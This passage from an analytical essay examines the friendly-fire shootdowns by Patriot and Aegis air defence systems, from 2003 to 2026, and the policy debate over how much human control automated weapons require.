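Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, which has similar automatic and semi-automatic settings, to find out how much an organisation affects its operators' trust. They argue that the Army favoured the machine and the Navy favoured people. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track and warned them in a 1991 manual that IFF equipment might fail.

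The comparison is limited because Patriot's crews were defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than many of the aircraft a ship has to identify. Under the Navy's manual, sailors also had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct IFF reply, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado reasoned the same way.

Favouring human judgement did not prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian one. The crew might have done better to trust the machine more.

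The Navy made another such mistake on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. One missile destroyed a jet after its two aviators ejected, and the other passed just behind the second jet.

The Gettysburg's IFF and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks. A new shift had come on duty without knowing about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the jets appeared as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the sailors believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The strike group's battle watch captain did not order a halt until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

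According to AP, the Navy's redacted investigation largely blamed sailors who had too little training and relied too much on technology. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), instead cites a lack of joint training, cohesion across the strike group and "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

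The sailors trusted equipment that they wrongly believed was working. Investigators did not publicly report that Aegis fired automatically or that the crew deferred to a missile label from its software. They held the captain responsible, judging that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. Their verdict was harsher than Central Command's in 2004, although they also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

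The episode supports Kahn and colleagues' view that training and procedures matter, but it weakens the contrast between the two services. The Navy had more people involved in the decision, yet they shared a false picture of the situation. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected Aegis ships across the fleet. As with Patriot in 2003, the people who had to decide did not know about a fault in their equipment.

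### The 2026 shootdowns

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the US campaign against Iran. All six aviators ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and that the cause of the incident was under investigation.

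Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the losses to the dangers of AI and recalled the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but it also reported that it was unclear what had hit the jets. Many observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous sources had told The Wall Street Journal that it was a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If a fighter pilot fired, the comparison with Patriot's operators would largely no longer apply. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, updated in the autumn, lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire, which does not establish whether automation played any part.

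The most recent case is equally unclear. In early December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The phrase could refer to a pilot's mistake, a faulty identification system or both.

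## How much control the humans had

The rules in 2003 left the decision to fire to people. On the best evidence, a person approved the shot at the Tornado. The missiles that killed White, however, launched automatically after an officer gave an order probably meant only as preparation.

### Who or what fired at the Tornado

In official accounts, the crew chose to fire. The Ministry of Defence wrote that "the Patriot crew launched the missile" and had about a minute to decide. According to the American Forces Press Service, Central Command found that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense". Neither account gives the firing mode, but Scharre writes that the battery needed human approval for each engagement and that the operator gave it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes Scharre's later book, which says the person who "made the call" was a 22-year-old second lieutenant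 fresh out of training.

Breaking Defense, a defence news site, says instead that Patriot batteries were in "automatic mode" at the time. Its article draws on Hawley's 2017 essay, which does not say this about the battery that shot down the Tornado. But Hawley writes that putting launchers on standby afterwards let the system "remain" in automatic mode, which implies units were already using it. FlightGlobal (2004) may have added to the confusion by reporting that the battery was "operating in autonomous mode", when the British summary meant that it was cut off from its headquarters.

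Both versions could be partly right. Hawley describes the batteries in the F/A-18 case as being in automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles. That wording suggests, but doesn't establish, that crews could choose the mode by type of target. If so, a battery might have fired automatically at ballistic missiles but needed approval to fire at an anti-radiation missile.

The evidence favours the view that a person approved the shot at the Tornado. The official wording does not settle the question, because people sometimes say that an operator fired when the machine did. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* says an operator fired two missiles at White's jet, although Hawley describes an automatic launch. But Scharre states the mode explicitly, and the minute available for a decision fits his account. If he is right, the Tornado's crew died despite a requirement for human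 approval, the safeguard many people want for autonomous weapons.

### How a safeguard became a firing command

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. Semi-automatic mode would have given them one, but Hawley says that ballistic missile engagements need more automation than that mode provides. Units therefore left the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. The effect of each setting depended on the other:

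| Firing mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Patriot cannot fire. | Patriot fires if a person authorises the shot. |
| Automatic | Patriot cannot fire. | Patriot fires unless a person stops it. |

In automatic mode, the human decision was whether to bring the launchers to ready. With a missile track already on the screen, the order to do so removed the last barrier to a launch. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would still have had to decide whether to fire.

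On 2 April the battalion's tactical director told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the first available launcher fired. Lewis's report for CNA describes the same mechanism, saying that the operator ordered the units to switch to "operate mode" and the system engaged the target a few seconds later.

Central Command's summary gives a different impression of what the staff intended. As quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it says the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery to "launch status". It adds that the soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but does not say how.

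In each account, an order changed the launchers' status and missiles then launched. The accounts differ on whether the staff wanted a launch at that moment. If they did, the system carried out their decision, and the main failure was the false report of a missile. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. His account is more persuasive because he had studied the Army's inquiry, but he does not say how he knows what the director intended.

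The operators could still have aborted the missiles in flight, but they had very little time. White's father said the missiles destroyed the jet less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch. In those seconds the director would have had to notice the unexpected launch, recognise that the track was false and order the abort. This supports Hawley's view that the Army board was too harsh in recommending a reprimand for not stopping the engagement.

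### What "positive human control" required

Hawley writes that systems such as Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army designed or used them. Officials could say a system met it even if that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The launch that shot down the F/A-18 would meet the requirement in that sense, because an officer was on duty and his order set it off.

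Part of the problem was that automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing. Hawley says it had few "decision leverage points", meaning places where operators could influence an engagement while the computer handled the rest. The standby procedure was meant to add one, but it worked only if the person giving the order remembered which mode the batteries were in.

The other part was that operators had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened, and then understand a sudden threat well enough to overrule the computer. Major General Vane described this as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". He adds that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that he is no longer sure what adequate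 training would be.

After 2003, the Army added oversight to the chain of command for engagements and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still happened in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no figures, so the changes may have reduced mistakes without eliminating them. The Patriot crews that held their fire in 2003 also show that people could sometimes supervise the system successfully, at least when they had time or the display was implausible.

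### Whether air defence set a precedent

Bode and Watts, two scholars of international relations, extend Hawley's criticism to air defence systems in general in a study published with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. They argue that human control over these systems has become "meaningless" in two senses: the systems are often too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and decades of small transfers of work to machines have left people with less to decide.

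They also claim that this practice has created an unspoken norm, in which militaries treat a minor human role as appropriate without having openly debated it. If so, states could agree to require meaningful human control but continue to interpret it as requiring very little of the operator.

To support this argument, Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied four sets of failures. One was the pair of Patriot shootdowns. The others were the shootdowns of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

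Every case ended in a shootdown, so the cases can show how control fails but not how often. Not all of them show a machine taking over a human decision. The Vincennes crew disregarded correct information from their own system, which Bode and Watts call "under-trust". They say it is unclear whether the launcher in the Iranian case was in manual or automatic mode, although Iran's explanation suggests manual. The operator had about 10 seconds to interpret the data and could not reach his superiors, so time pressure and poor information may have undermined human control even though a person fired.

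The claim about a norm is harder to establish, because people may not approve of a common practice. The American response to the shootdowns suggests some disapproval. Commanders introduced the standby procedure, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire, and the Defense Science Board later asked for more operator control. Bode and Watts acknowledge that militaries changed some tactics after such failures, but reply that this did not lead them to reconsider more fundamentally whether to keep adding automation.

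### Two policies from the same facts

Bode and Watts want a treaty to set minimum conditions for human control. Operators should understand how the system selects targets, where it is known to fail, and what is happening around them. They should also be able to question the system's output and abort an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a wide view of the airspace and did not know about a documented weakness in the software. The director in the F/A-18 case apparently did not realise what his order would do.

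These conditions support the campaigners' case that a person's presence is not enough. Bode and Watts endorse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' proposal for a treaty requiring meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a related position at the CCW in 2017. In a statement that Lewis quotes, it called for predictable weapons, human supervision with the ability to intervene, and limits on targets, place and duration.

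Lewis draws a different policy conclusion from the shootdowns. He argues in his report for CNA that CCW participants have put too much faith in a human decision at the moment of firing, since people also make bad decisions at that point. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and friendly fire accounted for 17% of US casualties in the 2003 fighting in Iraq (19 of 109).

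Those figures show that human judgement is fallible, but they provide little evidence about autonomous weapons. Patriot caused only one of the 19 casualties, which do not include the Tornado's British crew. At least 10 Marines died at Nasiriyah when American A-10 pilots attacked, believing that no friendly forces were there. The figures also leave out wrongful attacks that people prevented by deciding not to fire.

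Lewis makes a stronger argument when he looks for earlier chances to save White. Planners chose to put Patriot batteries in the Karbala Gap and did not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The E-3 crew did not do enough to build a shared picture of the airspace. Patriot's operators did not match the available information to their own tracks, and they did not consult higher headquarters, which may have known more. A rule about who presses the firing button would not have fixed any of these problems.

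He therefore wants human control throughout the targeting process, from planning and testing to the final decision. As evidence, he cites reforms that US and allied forces made in Afghanistan from 2009. The forces studied normal civilian activity before operations and planned alternatives to heavy weapons, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. However, soldiers still decided when to fire, so the reforms support adding earlier controls but don't show that the final human decision can be removed.

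Scharre gives the best reply to Lewis. He argues that people limited the damage in 2003 even though they failed to prevent it. Machines running the same software can repeat an error many times across a battlefield, which different people rarely do. A Patriot force that nobody could stop might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre says the operators quickly regained control, but neither shootdown involved a series of launches that someone had to stop. Scharre's argument gets better support from the battery that, according to Riggs's sources, held its fire when its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. If it had been in automatic mode with its launchers at ready, it might have fired at friendly aircraft.

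Lewis wants to keep human judgement, and Bode and Watts want operators to do more than press a button. They disagree more sharply about what international rules should aim for. Lewis wants the CCW to concentrate on reducing mistaken attacks. He argues that if autonomous weapons proved safer for civilians than human operators, the law of war might even require states to use them. Bode and Watts want operators to have real control over each targeting decision, because limits set in advance can fail.

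Patriot also shows why Lewis's test would be hard to apply. Its record looks poor when friendly shootdowns are counted as a share of its engagements, but good when they are counted as a share of friendly flights. A comparison between people and machines would have to use the same measure for both, in similar conditions.

### The talks and US policy

These arguments come from researchers and campaigners and are not evidence of any government's view of the case. The CCW talks still have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so neither approach to human control is close to becoming binding international law.

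The current US policy directive, issued in 2023, still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase leaves room for dispute over a case like White's, in which a person took the step that led to the launch, apparently without intending to fire.

In April 2026, ARI, an American advocacy group, used the F/A-18 shootdown to argue that the directive is not enough. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It bases the figure partly on research into how long drivers of automated cars need to understand a traffic situation. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

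The rule would not have helped the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot operators already had about a minute and lacked information more than time. (ARI says they had less than 10 seconds, but the British inquiry's figure is more reliable.) A five-second pause might have helped White if it had alerted the director that the system was about to fire. But the exemption would probably cover Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles.

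### What tighter control costs

The Defense Science Board recommended that operators be more involved in running a Patriot battery, with new software, displays and training to make this possible. It also accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system.

After White's death, the Air Force went further and required Patriot units to get specific permission for every engagement. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how the restriction would have affected missile defense. He reported in 2017 that similar limits were still in force.

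Hawley thinks highly automated air defence is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires enough missiles to overwhelm the defenders. Suppose 20 missiles arrive together and a crew has 60 seconds to engage them. If the crew needs five seconds to approve each shot, it can approve only 12, leaving eight missiles unopposed. Operators who trust the system too little can therefore also cause deaths.

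Automatic mode makes most sense when there are many missiles and few friendly aircraft, the opposite of conditions in 2003. But commanders cannot always choose a mode to suit one threat. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, in which a battery would need to fire quickly and still identify its targets carefully.
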